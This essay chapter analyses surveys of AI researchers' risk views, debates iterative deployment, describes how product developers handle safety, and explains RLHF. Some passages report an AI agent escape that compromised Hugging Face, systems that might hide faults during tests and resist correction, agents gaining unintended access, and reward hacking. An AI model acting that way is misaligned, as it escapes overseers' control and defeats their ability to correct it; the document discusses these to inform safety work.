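One person could contribute to both results. A researcher might think there is a 90% chance that AI-generated fakes will damage an election in the next few years, and a 10% chance that AI will eventually wipe out or permanently disempower humanity. She would answer "10%" to Grace's question, which puts her in the majority who gave at least that much. She would also be among the roughly 97% who did not name existential risk as their greatest worry, because she would name fake news. If 55 researchers out of 100 give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and 3 name it as their main worry, then at least 52 of the 55 worry more about something else.

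Her two answers are consistent if by "worry" she means the harm she thinks most likely. They are harder to defend if she also weighs how bad each harm would be. A 90% risk of a damaged election outweighs a 10% risk of human extinction only if extinction is less than nine times as bad, and hardly anyone believes that. A safety researcher could fairly tell her that her own estimate of the extinction risk should worry her more.

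She might reply that she had never worked out a probability before someone asked her for one, and that 10% seemed a reasonable way to write "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Or she might worry most about problems she can do something about. The headline percentages don't show whether a researcher has calmly accepted a 10% chance of disaster or made up the number on the spot.

O'Donovan and colleagues make a related objection to Grace's survey, that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, van Erven complains that its questions about extinction didn't specify how AI would cause it. Grace replies that there should be at least one survey on whether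 most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern.

Grace has a point, because the survey question from O'Donovan and colleagues at the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation can't show whether researchers worry about existential risk. People who name one worry may still have others, so the subtitle of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, "Our survey suggests not", goes too far. For instance, only 3.8% of answers mentioned inequality, yet when the team asked about it directly, a large majority of the same researchers feared that AI would harm some people more than others.

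The 3% for existential risk also depends on how the team defined its categories. A further 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, 2.0% superintelligent or sentient systems, 1.6% unspecified safety fears and 1.0% human disempowerment. Adding these to existential risk gives about 12%, if no answer fell into more than one category. Some people who wrote about malicious use may also have been thinking of catastrophes, such as an attack with a weapon that AI helped to design. Still, 12% is a small minority, and O'Donovan and colleagues are right that existential risk does not dominate researchers' worries.

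Many AI researchers expect both great benefits and great dangers. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a study by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 40.9% perceived both high risks and high benefits. In the London survey itself, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. This is consistent with Grace's result, because a researcher who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe may think the outcomes in the other 90% are very good.

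### Who the surveys miss

O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The analysis includes 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. Field's response rate was about 10%. Low response rates distort results most when the people who reply differ from those who don't, and the direction of that difference is hard to guess here because both people frightened by AI and people tired of hearing that it will kill everyone have a reason to respond.

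The London team drew its sample from people who had recently posted AI papers on a large preprint site. The sample included people who build models, scientists who apply AI in other fields, and social scientists who study it. Of these, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or government.

The industry researchers among them differed only slightly from academics. They were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%) and slightly more likely to name jobs (9% against 7%). Both groups were about equally likely to think that computer scientists understand the risks best.

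People's main worries varied more with their expectations about the technology than with their employer. About half the sample thought AGI was inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. People who doubt that AGI will arrive have little reason to fear it, and constant talk about it would understandably annoy them.

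None of this shows what downstream developers think. Neither Grace's sample nor the London team's could include a programmer who builds shop chatbots and has never published a paper. Field accepted people with a year of machine learning experience, but found most participants through conference papers and sent the survey to only about 20 LinkedIn contacts. Downstream developers may be more sceptical than industry researchers because they watch models fail at simple tasks every day, or more worried because they see how much access customers want to give those models. Or they may rarely think about catastrophe, in which case any probability they gave would be little more than a guess.

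The surveys are also old by the standards of AI. Tech Brew (2025) notes that O'Donovan and colleagues collected their answers before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were available. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought existing methods could produce it. Answers to these questions have probably changed the most, because AI systems have improved so much since then.

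More recent evidence suggests that concern has spread. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The survey question was about policy, and a researcher can want slower development without expecting extinction.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is more relevant because its signers all worked at frontier AI companies. They said there was a real risk of AI's capabilities accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control them. So a large number of builders share the safety community's central fear. But people chose whether to sign, so the letter can't show what proportion of builders agree.

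### Can developers learn from every failure?

Part of the disagreement is about method. Field uses researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach to AI safety and a philosophical one. Those who take the first start from current systems and look for problems that are already serious or getting worse. Those who take the second think about very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments that would be implausible for today's technology.

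*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is probably the best defence of the first approach. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should remain in control of, and that its effects will probably unfold over decades. They still consider it important, and put it in the same class as electricity and the internet.

They argue that inventing an AI method, building products that use it, and getting those products into widespread use each take time. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Organisations are especially slow to adopt new technology where mistakes are dangerous. If AI follows the same pattern, society will have time to notice problems and respond to them.

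Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power. They argue that the damage even a very capable system can do depends on its access to resources such as money, machinery and computer networks. People can restrict that access, monitor how the system uses it and keep a way to shut the system down. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can prevent misuse by changing only the model. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a sales campaign from a scam, so filters in email systems and browsers may offer better protection.

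Engineers can also draw on their experience of iterative deployment. Users do things that no tester thought of, so a safety plan written before anyone has seen the system fail may well guard against the wrong failures. Engineers are suspicious, too, of forecasts that extend a trend line. One of Field's respondents objected that, by the same logic, transistors would eventually shrink below the smallest physically meaningful length.

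Safety researchers accept most of this for ordinary faults. But they object that learning from a failure requires someone to be able to fix it afterwards, and nobody could release an improved version after an irreversible loss of control. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI before founding an alignment non-profit, now sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

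If each new release carries a 1% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one over 50 releases is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A policy of releasing and fixing looks sensible if developers can recover from a failure, because they repair the fault and later releases are safer for it. If they can't recover, the same policy has a 39% chance of ending in permanent disaster.

The 1% is invented, and nobody has the data to measure the real figure. The calculation also assumes that developers learn nothing between releases, but they could learn from small failures and near misses, and the risk of each release might fall. Much of the case for iteration depends on this possibility.

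Safety researchers have two objections to relying on iteration. First, small failures may be poor preparation for large ones. A system that could recognise a test might behave well until it was able to resist correction, and repairing the visible faults would only make developers more confident in it. Second, there may not be enough time. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports a warning from leading AI researchers that the world is not ready for a rapid "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development. Iteration is much less useful if the next system arrives before anyone has understood what went wrong with the last one.

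The escape of OpenAI's agents in August 2026 fits both views. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the agents compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and that OpenAI then paused some of its frontier development. Someone who trusts iteration can point out that people noticed the failure and paused some work, which gave them a chance to make changes. A safety researcher can respond that containment failed at a company with far more resources for safety than most, and that a more capable system might be harder to catch.

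The incident is a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about power, because the agents gained access that nobody had meant to give them. According to Axios, Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI, has imagined agents that go further by earning money and buying their own computing power. This is still hypothetical, but builders are already selling agents on the promise that they can act with little supervision. Restricting an agent's access makes it safer but often makes it less useful.

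Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". This implies that releasing models and fixing problems afterwards has been tolerable so far but soon won't be.

Developers have a record of fixing faults in ordinary software, which is a good reason to expect them to fix many of the faults in today's AI products. That record is much weaker evidence about systems that might hide their faults or resist repair, because almost none of it comes from such systems. Builders and safety researchers could agree on all the past evidence and still disagree about when it stops applying. Field's question about switching AIs off comes close to this disagreement, and it produced one of the widest gaps in the survey.

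### Does unfamiliarity make people less worried?

Field's simpler explanation for the disagreement is that many sceptics have not read much safety research. Field asked about terms including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal.

Field's detailed results show that at least 37% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence: 21% knew the idea well or a fair amount, and 16% knew a little. The true share is probably higher, because the remaining 63% combines people who had never heard of it with people who had only heard of it. In the abstract, Field mistakenly writes that only 21% had heard of it.

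People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in people's answers. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else. But only 23% of respondents knew that term so well, and 15% of that group is three or four people.

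These modest links may not mean that reading about safety makes people worry. People who are already worried have more reason to read about it, and some may have picked up both the vocabulary and the worry by joining the safety community. Field also calculated the correlations across all respondents, including the handful of safety researchers, who know these terms from their jobs and could account for much of the pattern.

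In an experiment, Field had respondents read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and then rate the statements again. Three were warnings about advanced technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that the readings had any effect.

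This is evidence that hearing the argument once is not enough to persuade sceptics. It is weak evidence about the effect of longer study, because the passages took less than five minutes to read. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

People can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. 51% of respondents agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what "instrumental convergence" means, but far fewer knew the term well. Another term on the list, "coherent extrapolated volition", is Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. An engineer could make AI products safer without needing that concept. The safety researchers in Field's survey knew less than other respondents about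 some standard machine learning concepts.

In Gates's interviews, machine learning researchers preferred texts that other machine learning researchers had written for them, with more technical content and less philosophy. Field's respondents likewise rated the passage by Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, the most convincing of the four. Both results fit Rogers's finding that people listen to others like themselves. But finding a passage convincing did not noticeably change what Field's respondents believed.

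A better test would be to give places on an AI safety course to a random half of applicants and compare the two halves a year later. If the half who took the course were more worried than the other half, unfamiliarity would explain at least some of the disagreement. Researchers could also check whether the course had changed how people test and release their products, since an engineer may come to fear a catastrophe without knowing what to do differently at work.

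## How do developers who ship AI products handle safety?

Most developers who build products on other companies' models say that safety matters a great deal, but their practices vary widely and are often informal. They usually use "safety" to mean avoiding faults in their own product, such as leaked customer data or offensive answers. Many lack the staff, information or authority to do more.

Surveys of AI researchers include almost none of these developers. *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) studies them directly. The team interviewed 18 developers for about an hour each and analysed 16 of the interviews, because two people gave no useful answers. These figures come from the latest version of the paper, from July 2025, and the number of interviews differs between versions. The team also surveyed 86 developers through a website that pays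 people to take part in research, and sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm or near-harm from AI.

### What developers mean by safety

The interviewers let developers describe safety in their own terms, and the answers fell into three groups. Some concerned data, such as private or biased training examples. Others concerned the model's behaviour, including unreliable answers and leaks of personal information. The rest concerned misuse, either by people who meant harm or people who relied on the product for something it wasn't built to do. Harmful, biased or inappropriate output came up most often, in 13 of the 16 interviews.

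Developers had answers to some of these practical problems. One developer who made AI products for banks masked customers' details before feeding the data to a model. Another, whose speech recognition had to work for children in rural areas, got local organisations to help collect recordings of more accents.

Nobody's main concern in these results is AI escaping human control, but the interviewers influenced this result by steering the conversation back when an answer turned to superintelligence replacing people or to carbon emissions. The study therefore can't show how many downstream developers worry about catastrophe. It does suggest that a developer who tells a safety researcher "we take safety seriously" may mean something quite different from what the researcher understands.

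The interviewees probably care about safety more than most developers do. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 people through Hugging Face and interviewed only 13 of them. The other five interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts.

### What developers rate as important and what goes wrong

In the survey, developers rated how important each concern was from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (extremely important). The table shows their average ratings alongside the share of incidents that involved each kind of failure. One incident can count in several rows.

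| Concern | Importance (out of 5) | Share of 874 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the data used for fine-tuning | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Data leaks and privacy breaches | 4.55 | 2% |
| Content of the data used for the original training | 4.52 | 0.5% |
| Storing and managing data | 4.35 | 3.1% |
| Malicious use | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Unreliable behaviour | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 4.24 | 32.4% |
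| Irresponsible or unintended use | 4.21 | 30.9% |

Developers ranked their concerns in almost the reverse order of how often each one appears in incidents. The three they rated highest each appear in fewer than 8% of incidents, while the three they rated lowest each appear in more than 30%. Unintended use ranked last, and Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay it too little attention. Their examples of unintended use include employers who fired people solely because an AI system recommended it.

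This is weaker evidence of misplaced priorities than it looks. Developers rated everything highly. Even for unintended use, 81% chose "very important" or "extremely important", and the highest and lowest ratings in the table differ by only 0.35 points. The database also overrepresents harm that outsiders can see. People notice a biased answer but can rarely trace it to bad training data, so the incident counts as an output failure. A fifth of the incidents involved safety-critical systems, such as self-driving cars, compared with about 9% of the projects that survey respondents described.

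Fine-tuning data may also matter less to many product teams than to the developers in this survey. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had put AI agents into use, and 14 of them ran existing models without further training. Such teams have no fine-tuning data to worry about, but customers can still use their products in unexpected ways.

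Gao and colleagues also asked how often developers took various safety measures, on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (a critical priority). Checking data quality (3.25) and following security practices (3.24) scored highest. Keeping clear documentation (2.93) and collecting users' feedback about safety (2.86) scored lowest, and about one respondent in eight never collected such feedback. Developers tested less often for misuse (2.94) than for bad behaviour by the model (3.22). This difference is more worrying than the small gaps in importance ratings, because it concerns what developers say they do.

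The scores are still quite good at face value, since a 3 means that a developer does something regularly, but the interviews suggest that regular testing isn't always thorough. Two developers who could both truthfully say in a survey that they test regularly did it differently. One picked a few questions at random and checked whether the answers looked safe. The other used automatic scoring to find doubtful answers and then had people review them.

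The researchers also left several measures out of the survey because fewer interviewees had mentioned them. These include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, monitoring it after release, and looking into its background before choosing it. The finding that developers do too little at the start of a project therefore rests mostly on what 16 people happened to bring up in interviews.

### From choosing a model to monitoring it

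Suppose a company sells booking software to medical clinics, and six of its staff build an assistant that answers patients' messages and books, moves or cancels appointments. They want it to be safe, and nobody is telling them to skip safety work.

The clinic team begins by comparing models. The documentation covers scores in mathematics and coding, but not what the model does when a patient mentions chest pain while asking for an appointment. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, the obstacles developers agreed with most strongly were poor documentation and a shortage of staff, which tied at 4.26 out of 5. Only five of the 16 interviewees described looking into a model's background, while eight said they relied on the companies behind their models to have handled safety properly. The clinic team also relies on the company behind its model, and picks the best-known provider.

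That shortcut is sensible because a large provider can run far more tests than six people can. But the provider tested a general-purpose model without knowing that this team would offer it to patients.

The team then looks for a benchmark, a standard set of test questions for comparing models. It finds several that test medical knowledge, but none that tests whether a booking assistant recognises an emergency. In the survey, 85% of developers agreed that they lacked suitable benchmarks and measures, and one interviewee said there was no metric for deciding whether a model is "safe enough". For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work on products built with language models, and one called the standard benchmarks "bordering on useless" for such work. Of the 20 agent teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 had no benchmark set.

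Twelve of the 19 people in a study by van der Maden and colleagues started with what they called "vibe checks", typing in messages and reading the replies. The researchers defend the practice as a necessary response to unpredictable models, and some participants made it fairly systematic. One, who was building a creative writing assistant, read the dialogue aloud and recorded scores out of ten in a large spreadsheet.

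Checking an assistant's replies by hand works well for tone, which people judge more accurately than most automated scores measure it, but badly for rare and serious mistakes. If the assistant mishandles one message in 1,000, a developer who tries 50 test messages has only about a 5% chance of seeing the problem. A group of clinics that receives 1,000 messages a day would see it about once a day.

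Suppose the team happens to find the fault. A patient writes that her chest has hurt since this morning, and the assistant offers her an appointment on Thursday at ten. The cause could be the instructions, a clinic document the assistant looked up, or the model itself. van der Maden and colleagues found that many practitioners have evidence that their product fails but can't tell which part to fix. The team adds a sentence about emergencies to the instructions, and the assistant now answers the same message correctly, but the team doesn't know whether it would do so if the patient worded the message differently.

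The team has no specialist to help. Larger organisations can share the work across teams. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes how Singapore's government technology agency tested two public chatbots, then began building a testing platform and a guardrails platform for all its product teams. Each team then has less to set up and gets tests that someone keeps up to date. The shared tests would still include the chest pain message only if someone who knew about clinics thought to add it.

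Before release, the team has to follow a company policy that the assistant must not give medical advice, but it isn't clear whether telling a patient to call an ambulance counts. Unclear policy came up at every stage of development in the study by Gao and colleagues, and 79% of survey respondents agreed that it was a problem. One interviewee's company banned "untrusted" third-party software without properly defining the word, so developers sometimes had to decide for themselves. Rules also varied between employers. One required datasets to be encrypted before transfer, while a small team elsewhere had only a verbal agreement to keep devices with sensitive data in the office.

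The company also hires someone to red-team the assistant, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave, but only after the team has finished building it. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teaming, found that testers are often brought in this late and become "the last pass" before launch. Fixing what they find may mean rebuilding something everyone thought was complete, which implicitly limits what they can challenge. Some organisations also test only for what an outside authority requires. One tester's job was to check that a social media company's bot didn't use words from a banned list. A bot can easily pass such a check and still do a lot of harm with permitted words.

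After release, patients can press a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Seventeen of the 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed collected some kind of user feedback. User feedback came last in the survey by Gao and colleagues, but they asked specifically about feedback on safety, and most feedback buttons only show whether a customer was pleased. The patient with chest pain might press thumbs-up because she got her appointment. A participant who worked on legal research similarly complained that a simple rating can't reveal which of several failures occurred.

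Patients' questions will also change, so tests that were adequate at launch may become less useful. Only two of the 16 interviewees complained about a lack of monitoring tools, yet 85% of survey respondents agreed that it was a problem. People tend to agree with obstacles suggested to them, so the high scores for every obstacle probably exaggerate how much each one holds developers back.

Of all the obstacles, developers were least likely to agree that safety measures make a product perform worse (64%, compared with 74% or more for every other obstacle). They were more likely to say that they lacked the people or the information to do the work. This order is more informative than the scores, because worse performance should have ranked near the top if most developers saw safety mainly as a hindrance to the product.

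Gao and colleagues conclude that safety research isn't reaching developers, and 86% of survey respondents agreed that gaps in their knowledge were a problem. The researchers recommend better model documentation and a practical checklist for each stage of development. The clinic team could use both, and a checklist might have prompted someone to ask about emergencies before choosing the model. But neither would provide the extra person to do the testing or establish who decides what to do with the results.

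### Agents that can change data

The clinic assistant is an agent because it takes actions as well as writing replies. If it misunderstands a message, it can cancel the wrong patient's operation. Developers have quickly become more willing to accept this kind of risk, according to the 2026 AI Engineering Report, a survey of more than 1,000 engineers by the investment firm Amplify Partners with the software companies Notion and Vercel. Among teams using agents, the share whose agents could add or change records rose from 52% to 89% in a year. More teams also used agents, so the share of all respondents with such an agent more than tripled.

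The most common guardrails were asking a person to approve actions and restricting the agent's permissions. Answers about other methods were scattered, and Amplify Partners found no consensus on how to monitor agents. It calls the two leading methods "fairly primitive", which is a little unfair to permission limits. If the clinic assistant has no permission to delete a patient's record, it can't do so even if it badly misreads a message, whereas an instruction not to delete records works only if the model follows it.

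All three companies behind the survey have a commercial interest in AI, and respondents chose to take part. Amplify Partners describes the respondents as "fairly AI-native", and founders and AI engineers were the largest group. The 89% figure is therefore probably too high for software companies in general. The increase is more credible if the survey reached similar people in both years. "Writing data" also covers actions with very different risks, from saving a draft for someone to read later to changing a patient's prescription.

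Pan and colleagues looked more closely at how teams limit their agents, combining their 20 interviews with a survey covering 86 systems in regular or trial use between April and November 2025. Of the systems whose developers answered the question, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Of the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check the agent's work. One team's agent investigated software failures and wrote reports for engineers, but could not change the live system. Other teams let an agent make changes only in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes do no damage, until its work had passed automatic checks.

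The teams adopted these limits mainly to make the agents work reliably, though a safety researcher would welcome most of them. They put quality and correctness ahead of security and assumed that a tightly limited agent would also be fairly secure. When practitioners ranked their challenges, 38% put technical performance first and only 3% chose governance.

This is encouraging because it means builders will adopt some safety practices without sharing the safety community's worries, but it also makes those practices fragile. If next year's model books appointments almost perfectly, the clinic team will have much less reason to pay someone to approve each one. A stranger could still try to trick the assistant with a cleverly written message, but guarding against that was never the team's main reason for requiring approval. Pan and colleagues think teams may keep people involved as a deliberate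 design choice. That seems more likely where mistakes are expensive, as in insurance, than where human checking is the largest remaining cost.

### Who can delay a release?

Suppose an engineer on the clinic team finds, three days before launch, that the assistant still misses some emergencies. In many software companies, she would take this to the product manager, who sets the team's priorities and whom engineers tend to see as deciding when to ship.

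Product managers, however, often think ethical decisions belong to their superiors or to specialist teams. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product roles. The managers mostly described themselves as upholding standards their superiors had set. One trusted that colleagues must already have approved a tool, because so many teams had to look at a product before launch. Engineers may therefore leave a decision to a product manager who thinks someone else has already made it.

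Managers also have personal reasons not to delay. One told Smith and colleagues that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". The most common safety measure in the survey, at 46.9%, was privacy precautions, which one person can take without slowing the product down. Only 14.2% had done any red-teaming, which usually needs money and a senior manager's support. The red-teaming figure probably understates how often AI product teams do it, because the survey was open to people who just used tools such as chatbots at work, and only about half the respondents called themselves product managers.

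People whose employers had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of reporting red-teaming. Smith and colleagues say they were 14 times as likely to report it, which is too strong, because a rise from 5% to 43% multiplies the odds by about 14 but the likelihood by less than nine. The policies may not be the cause, since a company that takes safety seriously is likely to write a policy and to test its products. Google funded the study, and a large technology company helped recruit the interviewees on the understanding that it would not see their answers.

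Specialist staff have had similar trouble. "Responsible AI" teams work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety inside companies, and have more in common with AI ethics than with the AI safety community. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, a 2023 study by Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff sometimes joined a project too late to make more than a few fixes before launch. When they asked for a delay, the manager in charge sometimes refused.

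Practices have improved since the earliest studies. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who work in the industry. Before about 2022, many developers hadn't thought of fairness or transparency as relevant to their jobs, and testing often depended on one enthusiastic colleague. More recent studies describe specialist roles, regular testing and, in some companies, compulsory checklists.

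Priorities have changed less. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development, and several describe leaders pushing back when it would cost money or delay a launch. The problem is worse at start-ups because they are trying to survive and seldom have a dedicated team. The studies span several years, and most participants were in the United States or Europe. But so many separate studies report the same pattern that it is unlikely to be limited to one company.

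Formal oversight doesn't guarantee that developers will think about the risks. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a company whose governance team provided training and active coaching. Yet one data scientist, when asked about possible problems, immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". Staff tended to assume that a project was fine if it didn't involve gender or race, so they overlooked privacy and safety. The clinic team could make the same mistake, because an appointment calendar doesn't seem to raise ethical problems.

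*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a position paper, argues that every organisation using frontier AI should be able to name who can stop a system, not just recommend a delay, and who is accountable for going ahead. It models this on a rocket launch, where the controllers ask each station in turn and a single "no-go" stops the launch. The engineer on the clinic team would then no longer have to win an argument with people whose promotions depend on the product's launch date.

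Managers can reasonably object that every AI product makes some mistakes, and that someone who can stop a launch but doesn't bear the consequences of the delay may stop too many. Clinics might also be relying on the assistant to shorten their phone queues. Rocket engineers can give one person a veto partly because they agree beforehand on which readings are acceptable, but many AI developers have no agreed measure of "safe enough". The clinic team would need to agree in advance how many missed emergencies, in how many test messages, should delay the launch, so that the decision doesn't depend on how nervous the veto holder is.

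Developers do sometimes accept a veto. One developer interviewed by Gao and colleagues regularly consulted the legal and compliance teams about sensitive customer data, and said that "if they say no, I just stop". Laws protect privacy, and it ranked first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities in the review by Deng and colleagues. This may also help explain why developers rated data problems above the failures that fill the incident database. If the engineer had found that the assistant was sending patients' records to the wrong people, she would probably have known whom to call, and that person could probably have stopped the launch.

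## Which methods from safety research became ordinary engineering?

Four methods that safety researchers invented or developed have become a normal part of building AI products. Laboratories train models on people's preferences between answers, and they write down how their models should behave. Builders also test models before release, sometimes by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and put filters around them. Safety researchers deserve much of the credit for preference training and the use of written principles in training. Testing and filtering came from software engineering, security and content moderation, and safety researchers mainly added new harms to look for. All four methods gave builders immediate benefits they wanted, apart from any reduction in risk.

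### Learning a goal from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts to earn more. Someone first has to write a rule for the reward, which is easy for a video game with a score and hard for most other tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike, Legg, Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Nobody knows how to write a formula that uses the robot's sensor readings to judge whether the egg is well scrambled, and a rough formula might reward something nobody wants. They linked this problem to Bostrom's worries about misaligned AI and to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

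Their solution became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict their choices, while the program trained to earn high scores from it. With about an hour of human feedback, the team taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, although they had no formula for judging one.

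Researchers had trained programs on human ratings before, mainly to solve control problems. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the approach to TAMER, a system in which people scored a program's actions. Christiano and colleagues credit this earlier work and describe their contribution as scaling it up to deep neural networks and more complex behaviour. Alignment researchers therefore made an existing method practical for the kind of model that companies would later sell.

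With a language model, people compare two answers to the same question. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the gap between the scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one of them:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three points gives about 95%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, and one point here corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

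The reward model learns by minimising a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B. If the person chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31 (using natural logarithms). If the person chose B, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising the scores of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, and it makes the largest corrections where the reward model scored the rejected answer far above the preferred one.

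The language model then trains to give answers that score highly. But the reward model only approximates human judgement, so pushing too hard can produce answers that score well and that people dislike. This is a form of the reward hacking described in *Concrete Problems*. To limit it, developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model:

r(answer) − β log(p_new(answer) / p_original(answer))

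Here p is the probability that each version of the language model gives that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the new version is ten times as likely as the original to give an answer, the penalty is 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23 points. A change is worth making only if it raises the average score by more than it raises the average penalty.

### How an alignment method improved the product

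Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. They also ranked four to nine of the model's answers at a time, and the team trained a reward model on the resulting comparisons, up to 36 per ranking. The team then trained the language model to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point, and called the result InstructGPT.

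Contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to answers from a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. On tasks that required using only information in the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's (21% against 41%). InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful, but it was no less biased.

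Some of this improvement came from imitating good examples rather than from RLHF. A fairer comparison is with a GPT-3 trained on the examples but not the rankings, and contractors still preferred InstructGPT's answers 73% of the time. Those contractors had also supplied the training data, but a separate group that had supplied none of it gave similar verdicts.

An alignment method made GPT-3 more useful because the model had learned to continue text from the internet, and a likely continuation is often a bad answer. In Lambert's example, a later model without this kind of training is given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplies the right name, then continues with unrelated text about gambling law and plant breeders. The knowledge is there, but a customer would struggle to use it. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022),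 the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had, using less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training.

A model that does what customers intend is also close to what they are paying for. Most requests to the model were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which have no correct answer for a program to check, so people's preferences were a better guide to quality than standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, even for potentially harmful requests, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. RLHF trains a model toward whatever the raters reward, so a company can use it to make a product more pleasant as easily as to make it safer.

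The researchers also considered whether the method would be adopted. RLHF made GPT-3 worse at some academic tests. They called this drop an "alignment tax", and OpenAI warned that methods with such a tax are "less likely to be adopted in practice". Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the RLHF training greatly reduced the drop. In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its service for developers, so customers benefited without having to know what alignment was. This was the first time OpenAI had applied its alignment research to a product. OpenAI acknowledged that a model that follows instructions better may also be easier to misuse.

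ChatGPT, released later that year, used nearly the same method. Lambert recalls that many companies still doubted they needed RLHF. Open developers often couldn't afford the human comparisons, which cost roughly $100,000 to $1 million. In 2023, direct preference optimisation (DPO) improved their options. It applies the same kind of loss directly to the language model, without a separate reward model. Lambert says preference training has been a basic requirement for releasing a good model since late 2023.

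RLHF now makes up a smaller part of training. For mathematics and coding, developers increasingly use programs to check a model's answers, for example by running its code, and reward the correct ones. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide to this newer approach, describes preference training as teaching "taste".

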